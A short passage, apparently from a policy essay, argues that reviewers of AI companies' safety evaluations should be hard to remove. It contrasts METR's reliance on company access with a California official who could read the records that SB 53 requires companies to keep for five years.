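That reviewer has to be hard for a company to remove. METR takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations but depends on them for access, and a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one. A state official with a legal right to see the originals would be in a stronger position. SB 53 already requires companies to keep those originals for five years, so California would mainly need to assign someone to read them.
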